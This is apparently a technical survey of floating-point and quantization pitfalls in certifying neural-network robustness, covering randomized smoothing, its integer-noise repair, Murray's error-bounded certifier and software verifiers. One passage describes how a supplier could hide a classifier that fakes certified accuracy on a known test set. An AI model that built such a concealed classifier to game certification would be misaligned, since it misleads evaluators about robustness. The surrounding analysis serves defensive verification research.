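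A simple test detects this by subtracting 0.824 from a number, adding it back, and checking whether the result equals the original number. For 0.0123, the subtraction gives −0.8117, which the computer rounds to −0.812. Adding 0.824 back gives 0.012, so 0.0123 fails. The number 0.012 passes because the same two steps return 0.012.

Voráček and Hein turn the test into a classifier that returns class 1 if (x − a) + a equals x in floating point, with a = 210/255, and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it would always return class 1.

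With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, every noisy copy of 210/255 received class 1. A simple statistical bound gives p = 0.9941 and a certified radius of 1.26, while the usual bound in smoothing programs gives a radius of 1.9. A ball of either radius around 210/255 contains every pixel value from black to white. But at 0, which is only 0.82 away, just 46 percent of the noisy copies received class 1, so the vote goes to class 0. Those 46 percent received class 1 because subtracting 210/255 happened to lose none of their digits.

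### False certificates for CIFAR-10

One noisy pixel gives only weak evidence about its original value, but an image has thousands of pixels. For a pixel value of at least five levels, with σ = 1, Voráček and Hein searched for the value within two levels of it that would be easiest to tell apart from it. More than 1 percent of the noisy versions of the original value could not have come from the second value.

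If a CIFAR-10 image has 1,536 such entries and an attacker changes them all in this way, the probability that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the altered image is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million, whereas in exact arithmetic the distributions of noisy copies would overlap by at least 88 percent. One can therefore infer almost nothing about the vote at the altered image from the vote at the original unless the base classifier ignores the low-order bits.

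They then built a classifier that uses those bits to recognize a stored image. It applies the one-line test to every entry, with *a* set to that entry's stored value, and recognizes a noisy copy only if every entry passes. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certifies a radius of 3.81 around the stored image. But raising 512 random entries by one level each moves the image by less than 0.09, and the classifier then recognizes at most 20 percent of the noisy copies.

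The full demonstration uses CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two, and a classifier that stores 1,000 test images. If a noisy copy matches a stored image, the classifier returns that image's class. Otherwise it uses only the first entry and returns class 1 if that entry is above 127 levels. Standard smoothing gives this classifier 100 percent certified accuracy at radius 3. But each of the 1,000 images has an adversarial example at distance 0.97. The attack lowers every entry except the first by one level, which destroys the match, and moves the first entry by 240 levels towards the wrong class.

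Some of the altered arrays contain values below black or above white, so they are not valid images. They still refute the certificates, which cover the whole ball. The 512-entry attack stays within the valid range unless it raises an entry already at its maximum.

A supplier who knows the test set could hide this classifier in a product. The product would use an ordinary network except when at least 90 percent of the hidden classifier's votes go to one class, which happens only close to the stored images. It would behave normally for customers and still get perfect certified accuracy on the test. The construction needs only linear layers and ReLUs, but mixing 32-bit and 64-bit steps would probably break it by destroying the low-order bits it reads.

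### Drawing the rounded pixel directly

Rounding each noisy pixel to a whole level before classification would erase most of this information, but floating-point errors could still push a value across a rounding boundary. Voráček and Hein estimate the risk at about one in a million per value, which leaves about 14 percent of noisy ImageNet copies with at least one value whose rounding is in doubt. Library routines that generate Gaussian noise also use floating point, and their errors are hard to bound.

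The repair avoids both problems by never adding floating-point noise. It draws the rounded noise directly, as a whole number of levels.

1. The base classifier gains a first step that rounds its input to whole levels and clips it at limits far below black and far above white. The smoothing proof allows any base classifier, so the radius formula stays the same.
2. The program calculates the probability of every possible value of the rounded noise. Each probability is the area under the bell curve from half a level below the value to half a level above. With σ = 0.5, or 127.5 levels, the noise rounds to 0 with probability 0.31 percent. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the table had 3,571 entries.
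3. It adds the probabilities up from the lowest value, multiplies each running total by 2^64 and rounds the results to whole numbers. These are the boundaries between noise values. The program computes them once, with as much precision as it needs.
4. For each image entry, it draws a random 64-bit whole number and finds the boundaries on either side, which determine the noise value.
5. It adds the noise value to the pixel as a whole number, so the addition is exact. One table works for every pixel value, because rounding a whole number plus noise gives the same result as rounding the noise first.
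6. It classifies the copies and computes p and σΦ⁻¹(p) as before.

A draw that lands exactly on a boundary is ambiguous because the boundary was rounded. The program counts any noisy copy that contains such a draw against the winning class. For 100,000 noisy copies of a 224×224 image, the chance of any ambiguous draw is less than 4 in a million.

The total should include failed copies, because the ordinary formula uses the probability that a noisy copy both survives and receives the class. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine out of ten noisy copies. If a class wins nine out of ten of the remaining votes, its share of those votes is 0.9, but the probability that a copy survives and receives that class is only 0.09. For a published filter of this kind, they found inputs that change class inside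 the radius computed from the share of remaining votes.

With the repair, the one-line classifier gets a radius of 0.6 around 210/255, which no longer includes 0.

### A fair coin

The repair needs only fair, independent random bits, 64 for each entry, because the Gaussian distribution appears only in the table. Computers normally produce such bits with a pseudorandom generator, which calculates its output from a starting value. Voráček and Hein suggest a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. For their own timings, they use PyTorch's ordinary integer generator and assume that its output is independent.

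An attacker may also tamper with the random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, changed one bit in every 64 inside a generator and made standard smoothing misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests of NIST, the American standards institute. Exact tables offer no protection if the generator's bits are biased.

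### Cost and effect on ordinary classifiers

The time per image depends on whether the program reuses its noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | ImageNet, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 9.82 s | 8.65 s |
| Repaired, each batch of noise used on all images before the next | 9.87 s | 8.67 s |
| Repaired, stored noise reloaded for each image | 10.47 s | 12.36 s |
| Repaired, new noise for each image | 31.70 s | 129 s |

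Computing the table takes another four to six minutes, once for each noise level. The claim that the added time is negligible relies on the second row, which requires all the images to be available in advance, as in a benchmark. A service that receives images one at a time would have to reload stored noise or generate new noise. The extra time matters because smoothing is already slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls its main weakness.

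Reusing noise leaves each certificate valid, but if one fails, others may fail with it. The 99.9 percent confidence holds only if nobody chose the image knowing the noise, so a service that reuses noise should at least keep it secret.

For ordinary classifiers, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between standard smoothing and the repaired version. They tested several published networks on 500 CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images. For one CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2 percent with standard smoothing and 60.0 percent with the repaired version. The largest difference on CIFAR-10 was one percentage point, in favour of the repaired version.

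The repair barely lowered certified accuracy on these networks, which suggests that the networks ignore the low-order bits it erases. But the experiment didn't search for adversarial examples inside the standard certificates, and any false certificates would still count towards certified accuracy. The repaired certificates don't show that the standard ones are valid either, because the repaired ones apply to a base classifier that rounds its input. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* reported attacks on smoothed classifiers, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them and suspect that some of the apparent successes were due to chance in the random votes.

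To handle inputs that are not whole numbers, the system can round each array to a fine grid before smoothing and reduce the certified radius to allow for the rounding. With a grid spacing of 1/1000, rounding moves a CIFAR-10 array by at most √3072/2000, or about 0.028. The original and the altered array can each move by that much, so the radius shrinks by at most about 0.055.

For photographs, the system can avoid this loss by adding the whole-number noise right after decoding, before the resizer produces fractional values.

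### Integer-only smoothing

*Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed smoothing without floating-point numbers, mainly for phones and other small devices. The network computes with 8-bit integers, and the attacker may change pixels only by whole levels. The noise follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number n a probability proportional to exp(−n²/2σ²). On a desktop processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 55.8 seconds, compared with 194.4 seconds for ordinary smoothing of a 32-bit network.

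The repair draws noise from a rounded Gaussian and treats the rounding as part of the base classifier, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's theorem still applies. A discrete Gaussian is a different distribution and needs its own theorem. Lin and colleagues replace Φ⁻¹ with the corresponding inverse for the discrete distribution. This inverse rises in steps, so with σ equal to one level, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 both give a radius of two levels. Voráček and Hein point out that the proof treats probabilities on the same step as equal, and they could not verify the theorem.

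A small example refutes the general theorem, if the inverse has its usual meaning (the smallest whole number whose cumulative probability reaches p). Suppose a classifier reads three whole numbers and returns class 1 if their sum is at most 2 or if all three equal 1. With σ = 1, a noisy copy of (0, 0, 0) receives class 1 with probability 0.943, and the formula gives a radius of 2. At (1, 1, 1), which is 1.73 away, the probability is 0.448, so the smoothed classifier returns the other class. The example doesn't necessarily refute the radii that Lin and colleagues reported, because their experiments used much more noise.

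### Smoothing without randomness

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) removes the randomness, but for a different distance, L1, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all input entries. In the simplest version of the method, each entry has a splitting value, and the network's input shows only whether the entry is above or below it. Changing an entry therefore has no effect unless the splitting value lies between its old and new values.

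If the splitting value is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length 2λ, this happens with probability |δ|/(2λ) for a change of δ. The probability that the network's input differs anywhere in the image is at most the L1 distance divided by 2λ. No class's share of the vote can change by more than that, so the winning class stays ahead within an L1 radius of λ times its lead over the runner-up.

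This argument doesn't require the splitting values of different entries to be independent, so a single random number can set them all by shifting a fixed pattern. For 8-bit images, that number has only 2λ × 255 possible values, so the program can try them all and compute the exact vote. At the highest noise setting on CIFAR-10, this takes about 3,090 network evaluations and 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 100,000 evaluations and 13.44 seconds for the best earlier randomized method. The splitting values lie halfway between pixel levels, so rounding cannot change the outcome of a comparison.

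Levine and Feizi certified 36 percent of CIFAR-10 test images at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 27 percent for the earlier method. That radius allows a total change of 1,020 levels, too few to change all 3,072 entries by one level each. It guarantees an L2 radius of only 4/√3072, or about 0.07. The method therefore suits defense against attacks that concentrate on a few entries, but it can't replace the repaired Gaussian method for L2 certificates.

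Binary data, such as which people in a network are linked, needs a different kind of noise. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (2024) describes a scheme that flips bits at random and certifies how many bits an attacker can add and delete without changing the prediction. Flipping bits involves no floating-point sum that an attacker could exploit, but the certificate can be harder to compute. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes that computing certificates for discrete data is in general a combinatorial problem, whereas the certificate for Gaussian noise has a simple formula.

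### An earlier warning from differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the people in a database by adding random noise to the statistics computed from it. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found that the usual floating-point procedure for generating Laplace noise never produces certain values. An attacker could use these gaps to breach the privacy guarantee with a few queries. All four publicly available general-purpose systems were vulnerable. According to *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, the low-order bits of a noisy result often reveal the value before noise was added.

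Later work, including *Are We There Yet?* (2021), extended the attacks, and the privacy framework OpenDP adopted mechanisms that account for floating-point errors. Early smoothing certificates drew on ideas from differential privacy, but the warning about low-order bits reached smoothing research later. Mironov also exploited flaws in the noise sampler, whereas Voráček and Hein need only the rounding that occurs when the noise is added.

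Voráček and Hein's repair does not appear to have become standard practice. *RRISE* and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* still describe smoothing as adding continuous Gaussian noise, although this doesn't show how their code draws the noise. The repair takes little programming, since Voráček and Hein only had to change two lines and add one class to make an existing smoothing program use stored noise.

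## Certificates for the floating-point program itself

Certificates for conventional networks, unlike those from randomized smoothing, need a proved limit on how far rounding can move the scores. Several methods provide one, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the order of the program's additions.

### Interval bounds and the order of a sum

A verifier that computes with intervals can allow for rounding by rounding each interval outward, the lower end down and the upper end up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 and 0.004. The exact sum, 1.004, lies between the neighbouring numbers 1.00 and 1.01, so the verifier returns the interval from 1.00 to 1.01. This interval contains the program's result whether the program rounds up or down.

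Szász and colleagues prove that an interval computed this way always contains the exact sum, and also contains the program's result if the program adds in the same order and precision as the verifier. The proof follows the sum one addition at a time. Before each addition, the program's two operands lie in the verifier's intervals. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program's rounded sum can't fall below the verifier's rounded-down lower end or rise above its rounded-up upper end.

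The verifier's interval can miss the program's result if the two add numbers in different orders, as happened with the Order3 network. With ω again equal to 2^24, a float32 verifier that computes 1 + 1 + ω from left to right gets 2 and then ω + 2, both exactly, so its interval contains only ω + 2. A program that starts with ω loses both ones to rounding and returns ω.

If the program's order of additions can vary, a verifier could look for the order that gives the smallest result and compute a lower bound in that order, which would then hold for every order. No simple sorting rule always finds that order. Adding ω and three copies of 1.25 from largest to smallest gives ω + 6, because each addition rounds up, while adding from smallest to largest gives ω + 4. With other numbers or another rounding mode, a different order gives the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general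 search is NP-hard, since earlier work proved this for the similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error.

Verifiers that carry linear functions from layer to layer have the same weakness, because they reduce to interval arithmetic for a sum of constants. DeepZ and RefineZono also widen the interval at every addition to allow for a program with lower precision, but the widening is too small for the sum of nine ones and ω. A program that starts with ω returns ω, while a verifier that adds the ones first gets a lower bound above ω.

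### An error bound for every order

The bound Murray uses for sums of n products avoids the search. Its error factor, (1 + u)^n − 1, holds for every order of summation because each product goes through at most n roundings, one when it is computed and one in each of at most n − 1 additions. Textbooks often replace this factor with nu/(1 − nu), which is slightly larger and easier to compute but requires nu to be below 1.

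Summing 1, 1 and ω takes two additions and no multiplications, so the factor is (1 + u)² − 1 and the largest possible error is just over 2. The exact sum is ω + 2, so the bound allows results from just below ω to just above ω + 4, including the ω that the interval missed.

Each unit in the first layer of a dense MNIST network adds 784 products, so the factor nu/(1 − nu) is 4.7 × 10^-5 in float32 and 0.62 in float16. If the absolute values of a unit's products add up to 20 and the exact sum is 3, the float32 error is at most about 0.0009, but the float16 bound is about 12, four times the exact sum. Using (1 + u)^n − 1 instead lowers the float16 factor only to 0.47. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, nu is 1.5 in float16, so nu/(1 − nu) no longer applies, and (1 + u)^n − 1 is 3.5.

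These factors are large partly because they allow for the worst order, in which one product passes through every addition. If a program instead adds neighbouring products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, none of 784 products passes through more than ten additions. The factor then covers 11 roundings and is 0.0054 in float16. Knowing the order can therefore make the bound about a hundred times smaller.

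### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if no operation overflows. A running total can overflow in one summation order but not in another, even if the exact sum is small. The bound also assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest number in the stated format. If the hardware always rounds in one direction, the relative error can be twice as large, so u must be doubled.

The error bound also depends on the format of the accumulator, which holds the running total. Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32. For 784 products, the sum then has an error factor of about 4.7 × 10^-5, and rounding the final result to float16 adds a relative error of at most 4.9 × 10^-4. The pure float16 bound is far too pessimistic for such hardware. However, a float32 bound is invalid if the hardware accumulates with fewer bits than float32.

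Some software also replaces very small results with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and float64 and offers no supported way to turn it off. He shows that raising the absolute error term to about 10^-38 per operation in float32 is enough to account for this.

Convolution based on the Fourier transform, like the Winograd algorithm, falls outside the bound altogether and needs its own analysis.

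### Murray's method, layer by layer

The bound for a single sum must still be extended to a whole network and a whole ball of inputs. Murray does this for Lipschitz certificates by keeping the Lipschitz constant of f and separately bounding the distance between the program's values and the values of f.

The calculation uses the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For layer k, let s_k be the spectral norm of the weight matrix, t_k the spectral norm of the matrix of its entries' absolute values, and b_k the bias vector. Let κ be (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The exponent is n + 1 because adding the bias introduces one more rounding.

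1. **Size of the values.** The longest input in the ball has length at most R_0 = ‖x‖ + ε. After layer k, the exact values have length at most R_k = s_k R_(k−1) + ‖b_k‖, since a ReLU never lengthens a vector.
2. **Overflow.** The program's values entering layer k have length at most R_(k−1) + D_(k−1), where D_(k−1) is the deviation bound from the previous layer. Multiplying this by the length of a unit's weight vector limits the sum of its absolute products. If that limit, enlarged for rounding and the bias, is below the format's largest number, the unit can't overflow. A separate check covers the individual products.
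3. **Deviation.** The program receives the same floating-point input as f, so D_0 is 0. After layer k, the program's values differ from the exact ones by at most D_k = (s_k + κt_k)D_(k−1) + κt_k R_(k−1) + u‖b_k‖, plus a tiny term for results near zero. The first term carries forward the earlier error, and the others add the new rounding errors.
4. **Margin.** The last layer needs a similar bound on the difference between two scores. Their rounding errors may have opposite signs, so the method adds the two allowances instead of letting them cancel.
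5. **Decision.** The program's margin at the centre must exceed Lε plus the two deviation bounds, one for the centre and one for the rest of the ball.

Consider a float32 network with no biases, two hidden layers and an R_0 of 10. If the first layer has 784 inputs, s_1 = 1 and t_1 = 5, the deviation after it is at most 4.7 × 10^-5 × 5 × 10, or about 0.0023. If the second layer has 128 inputs, s_2 = 1 and t_2 = 4, it adds about 0.0003, for a total of 0.0026. If s_2 were 2, the second layer could also double the first layer's error.

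Suppose that, in the output layer, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 1 and the sum of their elementwise absolute values has length 1.4. The margin then deviates by at most about 0.0028 in the ball and 0.0027 at the centre. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the check for f requires a margin of 0.3 and the check for the program requires about 0.3055. In this example, extending the guarantee to the program raises the required margin by less than 2 percent.

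The method applies to activation functions that don't introduce rounding, such as ReLU and absolute value. Sigmoid, tanh and residual connections would need additional error terms. Murray implemented it for dense ReLU networks and L2 balls. He expects the theory to cover ordinary convolution too, given sound bounds on the spectral norms.

### Norms that are never too small

Common methods such as power iteration converge to the spectral norm from below, so they can underestimate it, which would invalidate the check. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) instead uses Gram iteration, which converges from above. This is the exact-arithmetic certifier for which Murray found the false certificates described earlier.

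The method starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. For the hidden layers in Murray's tests, it is 4 to 16 times too large, and these factors multiply across layers. Gram iteration reduces the excess by repeatedly replacing a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After k steps, the 2^k-th root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm.

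For a 128×128 matrix, the Frobenius norm is at most √128, or 11.3, times the spectral norm. After 12 steps, taking the 4,096th root reduces that factor to 1.0006.

Tobler and colleagues' certifier did this in exact rational arithmetic, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray computes the matrix products in float64 and adds a proved bound on their rounding errors. Computing all the norms for that network this way took 19.5 seconds. For the three image networks from the earlier work, the resulting bounds matched the exact method's to within 3.5 parts in 10^11.

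### The cost in certified inputs

Murray tested the certifier on full test sets. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS is a physics task with 28 numerical inputs. The middle column uses only the proved bounds, and the last column also uses measurements from a float64 copy of the network.

| Network | Certified for f | Certified for the float32 program | With float64 measurements |
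|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 units per layer | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 loses far more certificates than the others because its inputs are long relative to the radius ε. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input, while the allowance for an attacker grows with ε. A CIFAR-10 input has an average length bound of 29.2 and an ε of only 0.141, a ratio of 207, so on average the deduction for rounding is slightly larger than the deduction for the attacker's changes. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers, but its ratio is 35 and it loses only 1.16 percentage points.

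The loss also rose with width, from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points as the hidden layers of the HIGGS network grew from 128 to 1,024 units. Using measurements kept the loss to at most 1.4 points.

Measurements help because the proved bounds are much larger than the actual errors. A float64 copy of the network has a very small proved bound on its deviation from f. Adding that bound to the measured difference between the float32 and float64 values gives a valid bound on the float32 program's deviation at the centre. One measurement can't determine the rounding error elsewhere in the ball, but it does give the lengths of the hidden vectors at the centre. Adding the most that an input change of ε can lengthen them gives a smaller R_k for the whole ball, which reduces the deviation bound without running the network on every point.

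Computing the norms took a few seconds to a few minutes for each network. Certification then took 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, or 5 to 16 milliseconds with measurements. The certifier rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found for ordinary networks. For float64 programs, accounting for rounding lost no certificates on the test sets. For float16 programs, the certifier approved no inputs, as expected from the size of the float16 factor.

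### Comparison with ERAN

Jia and Rinard remarked in their work on false certificates that users who wanted sound results had few choices, especially for accelerated inference. According to Murray, ERAN is the only other public verifier that accounts for the network's floating-point execution and has been demonstrated on networks of this size. He compared his certifier with ERAN's GPUPoly component, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors.

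GPUPoly's float32 mode does its own calculations in float32, and the outward rounding accumulates until the bounds are nearly useless. Murray therefore also built a less strict version that analyses the network in float64 and allows for float32 rounding in multiplications but not fully in additions. Its results show how much the method might achieve with a more precise analysis, but they are not valid guarantees for a float32 program. The table gives the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified.

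| Network | Murray, for f | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, for f | GPUPoly, generous float32 version | GPUPoly, own float32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |
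| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certifies more images for f than Murray's method does, but far fewer for the float32 program. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product and carries these allowances backwards through the layers, where they compound, whereas Murray's method carries one number per layer forwards. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

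GPUPoly certifies L∞ boxes, so Murray gave it boxes that fit inside his L2 balls. This favors GPUPoly, because robustness on the smaller region is a weaker property to prove. However, all the networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which suits Murray's method, so the results don't show how the tools would compare on networks trained for DeepPoly.

The GPUPoly paper says that the tool's float32 mode covers every order of addition, and Murray takes this as given. Szász and colleagues doubt similar claims about ERAN, and the sum of nine ones and ω again shows why. GPUPoly widens each product by one floating-point step and rounds its own additions outward. If it adds the ones first, its lower bound is ω + 6, but a program that starts with ω returns ω, which is below that bound.

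### What the machine has checked

Murray's method, as proved on paper, covers every order of addition because its dot-product bound does. He wrote the machine-checked proofs for Rocq, a program that checks each logical step, using a library of rounding-error theorems that fixes the order as left to right. The machine-checked version therefore covers only that order, and extending it to others relies on a standard textbook proof.

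Rocq checked all the main theorems, including the spectral-norm calculation, but the proofs assume ten standard facts about spectral norms. The extension to programs that replace tiny results with zero is not machine-checked. The certifier, about 2,000 lines of Python, is not machine-checked either, so a programming error could still produce a false certificate. Murray tested its exact-arithmetic part against the earlier verified certifier and audited the rest.

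He used generative AI to help develop both the proofs and the code. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but nothing comparable checks the Python code. A person still has to confirm that the theorem states the intended property.

The tests ran each network one operation at a time on a single processor thread, and Murray checked that this execution followed the assumed rounding rules. A GPU deployment would need its own check because merged operations and special accumulators may follow different rules.

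### Verifying the code bit by bit

A program written in C specifies the order of its operations, so a software verifier can analyze the exact floating-point results. Rounding can break even simple properties. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, and a verifier for the real-valued function would correctly prove this. In float32, however, the program's output decreases from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286.

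*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks of this kind, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The expected answers, 450 "safe" and 462 "unsafe", came from the construction of the tasks, exhaustive tests or known counterexamples. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per task.

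| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, 11 percent of the verdicts were correct, 3 percent were wrong and the rest were inconclusive. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify an unsafe program as safe. PeSCo's ten wrong "safe" verdicts are more serious because they amount to false certificates.

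Many failures involved calls to the C mathematical library. When Manino and colleagues supplied one library's source code for these functions, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the affected tasks disappeared. But the same change caused PeSCo and CPAChecker to give many wrong verdicts.

Size was the other obstacle. The average tool solved 42 percent of the tasks about single layers, which had only two to ten entries, but less than 10 percent in every category of complete networks. In one of these categories, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks, ten of them for networks with just four units per layer. ESBMC's progress has been uneven. The 2024 version solved 162 of the 912 tasks, the 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none wrong.

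*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents FMIPVerify, a tool whose approach lies between code verification and error bounds. It encloses the floating-point calculation in real-valued intervals and gives the resulting constraints to a mixed-integer solver. Murray reports that its tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7×7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of his.

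As Manino and colleagues point out, tools in the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, are supposed to analyze real-valued networks, so the competition doesn't require proofs about code. Its 2026 rules on numerical tolerance, described earlier, apply only to counterexamples, so a proof need not leave any margin for rounding.

A counterexample found in one program usually remains a counterexample in another, but not always. When Manino and colleagues translated two groups of competition benchmarks into C, they could not reproduce any of the known counterexamples for 2 of the 208 properties listed as violated.

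### Fixing the environment instead

A team that relies on a proof for one order of addition has to control the kernels, the routines that carry out each operation on the processor. A deterministic kernel gives the same output whenever it receives the same input batch. For example, its parallel threads can't add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

An image can get different scores in different batches even when the program is deterministic. A GPU library may split each long sum among many processor cores to keep them busy when the batch has one image, but give each core whole sums when it has a hundred. Both methods can be repeatable and still add the numbers in different orders. A batch-invariant kernel avoids this by dividing each sum the same way for every batch size.

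The main drawback is slower execution. Dividing the work among cores in a way that suits a hundred images may leave most cores idle when there is only one, while a division chosen for one image adds unnecessary work for a hundred. The team also can't let the library choose the fastest algorithm for each case. The slowdown depends on the hardware and the mix of batch sizes, so a team has to measure it on its own workload.

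A verifier that models the kernel's order of additions can use interval bounds that follow that order, or the smaller error factor for pairwise addition if the kernel adds that way. But the model must match the kernel exactly, including the accumulator's format and any fused operations. A library update or a different GPU can change the order and invalidate the proof. A certificate based on a bound for every order remains valid after such a change if the kernel still computes plain sums of products with the assumed precision and rounding.

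## Integer networks and models converted after certification

Proofs about floating-point programs have to allow for rounding errors that depend on the order of addition. Integer sums have no such errors. Many phones and embedded devices run networks in 8-bit integers to save memory and energy, but teams usually train a network in floating point and convert it afterwards. If they certified it before the conversion, the certificate applies to a different function from the one they deploy.

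### From real numbers to 8-bit codes

The conversion, called quantization, replaces each real number with an integer code. It uses a scale s, the step between neighbouring codes, and a zero point z, the code for 0. A number v gets the code v/s + z, rounded to an integer, and a code q represents the number s(q − z).

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 50, the codes from 0 to 255 cover the numbers from −1.00 to 4.10. The number 1.237 gets the code 112, which represents 1.24. Within the range, the rounding error is at most half the scale, or 0.01. The number 5.00 would need the code 300, so the program stores 255, which represents 4.10. This clipping, called saturation, causes an error of 0.90 here and can cause larger ones.

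A layer multiplies the codes of its weights and inputs and adds the products in a wider integer format. Suppose the weights have a scale of 0.01 and the inputs a scale of 0.02. After the program corrects for the zero point, each unit of the sum represents 0.0002, so a sum of 8,130 represents 1.626. If the layer's outputs have a scale of 0.05, the program multiplies the sum by 0.004 and gets 32.52, which it rounds to 33, so the next layer receives 1.65 instead of 1.626.

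Rounding only the weights produces another ReLU network, which ordinary verifiers can analyse. Most integer hardware also requires rounding the activations, the values that pass between layers, which turns each neuron's output into a step function. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) compares the two cases on a tiny network with two inputs. Over a small set of inputs, rounding only the weights changed the output by up to 0.044, and rounding the activations as well changed it by up to 0.067.

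### Robustness at different precisions

One might expect a network that is robust in both 10-bit and 6-bit arithmetic to be robust in 8-bit arithmetic too. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, show that this does not follow. Their example contains a chain of three neurons, which halves the input x, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies by 1.5. After each multiplication, the program drops any binary digits that don't fit. For x = 1.5, the values are:

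| Digits after the binary point | x/2 | 1 − x/2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two digits, the last rounding lowers the output. With one digit, the first rounding lowers x/2, which the subtraction turns into a higher output. A decision boundary between 0.25 and 0.375 therefore puts the two-digit version's output in a different class from all the others. In the full network, for inputs within 1 of x = 1.5, the two-digit version has an adversarial input, while the one-digit and three-digit versions are robust. For inputs within 2 of x = 4.5, only the two-digit version is robust.

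Rounding to the nearest number doesn't prevent this. With one, two and three binary digits, 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, including the 784 inputs. They used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to check the real-valued network and their own exact method to check the integer versions. The L∞ radius was one or two pixel levels. Every check finished for 244 images. The table shows how many of these fall into each of four groups.

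| Bits | Both networks robust | Only the real-valued one robust | Only the integer one robust | Neither robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The third column shows how often a certificate for the real-valued network would have been false for the integer one. This happened for 2.9 percent of the images at 8 bits and 0.4 percent at 10 bits. Most of the 61 cases at 6 bits appear to result from lost accuracy, since the 6-bit network classified only 73.4 percent of the unaltered images correctly. Robustness generally improved with more bits, but some images were robust at 7 bits and not at 9 or 10.

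*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports similar reversals for small networks trained on the Iris and Vocalic datasets. It suggests that the affected properties may already have been close to failing, so any small change in the implementation could reverse the verdict. This would also explain why reversals were rare at 9 and 10 bits in the MNIST test.

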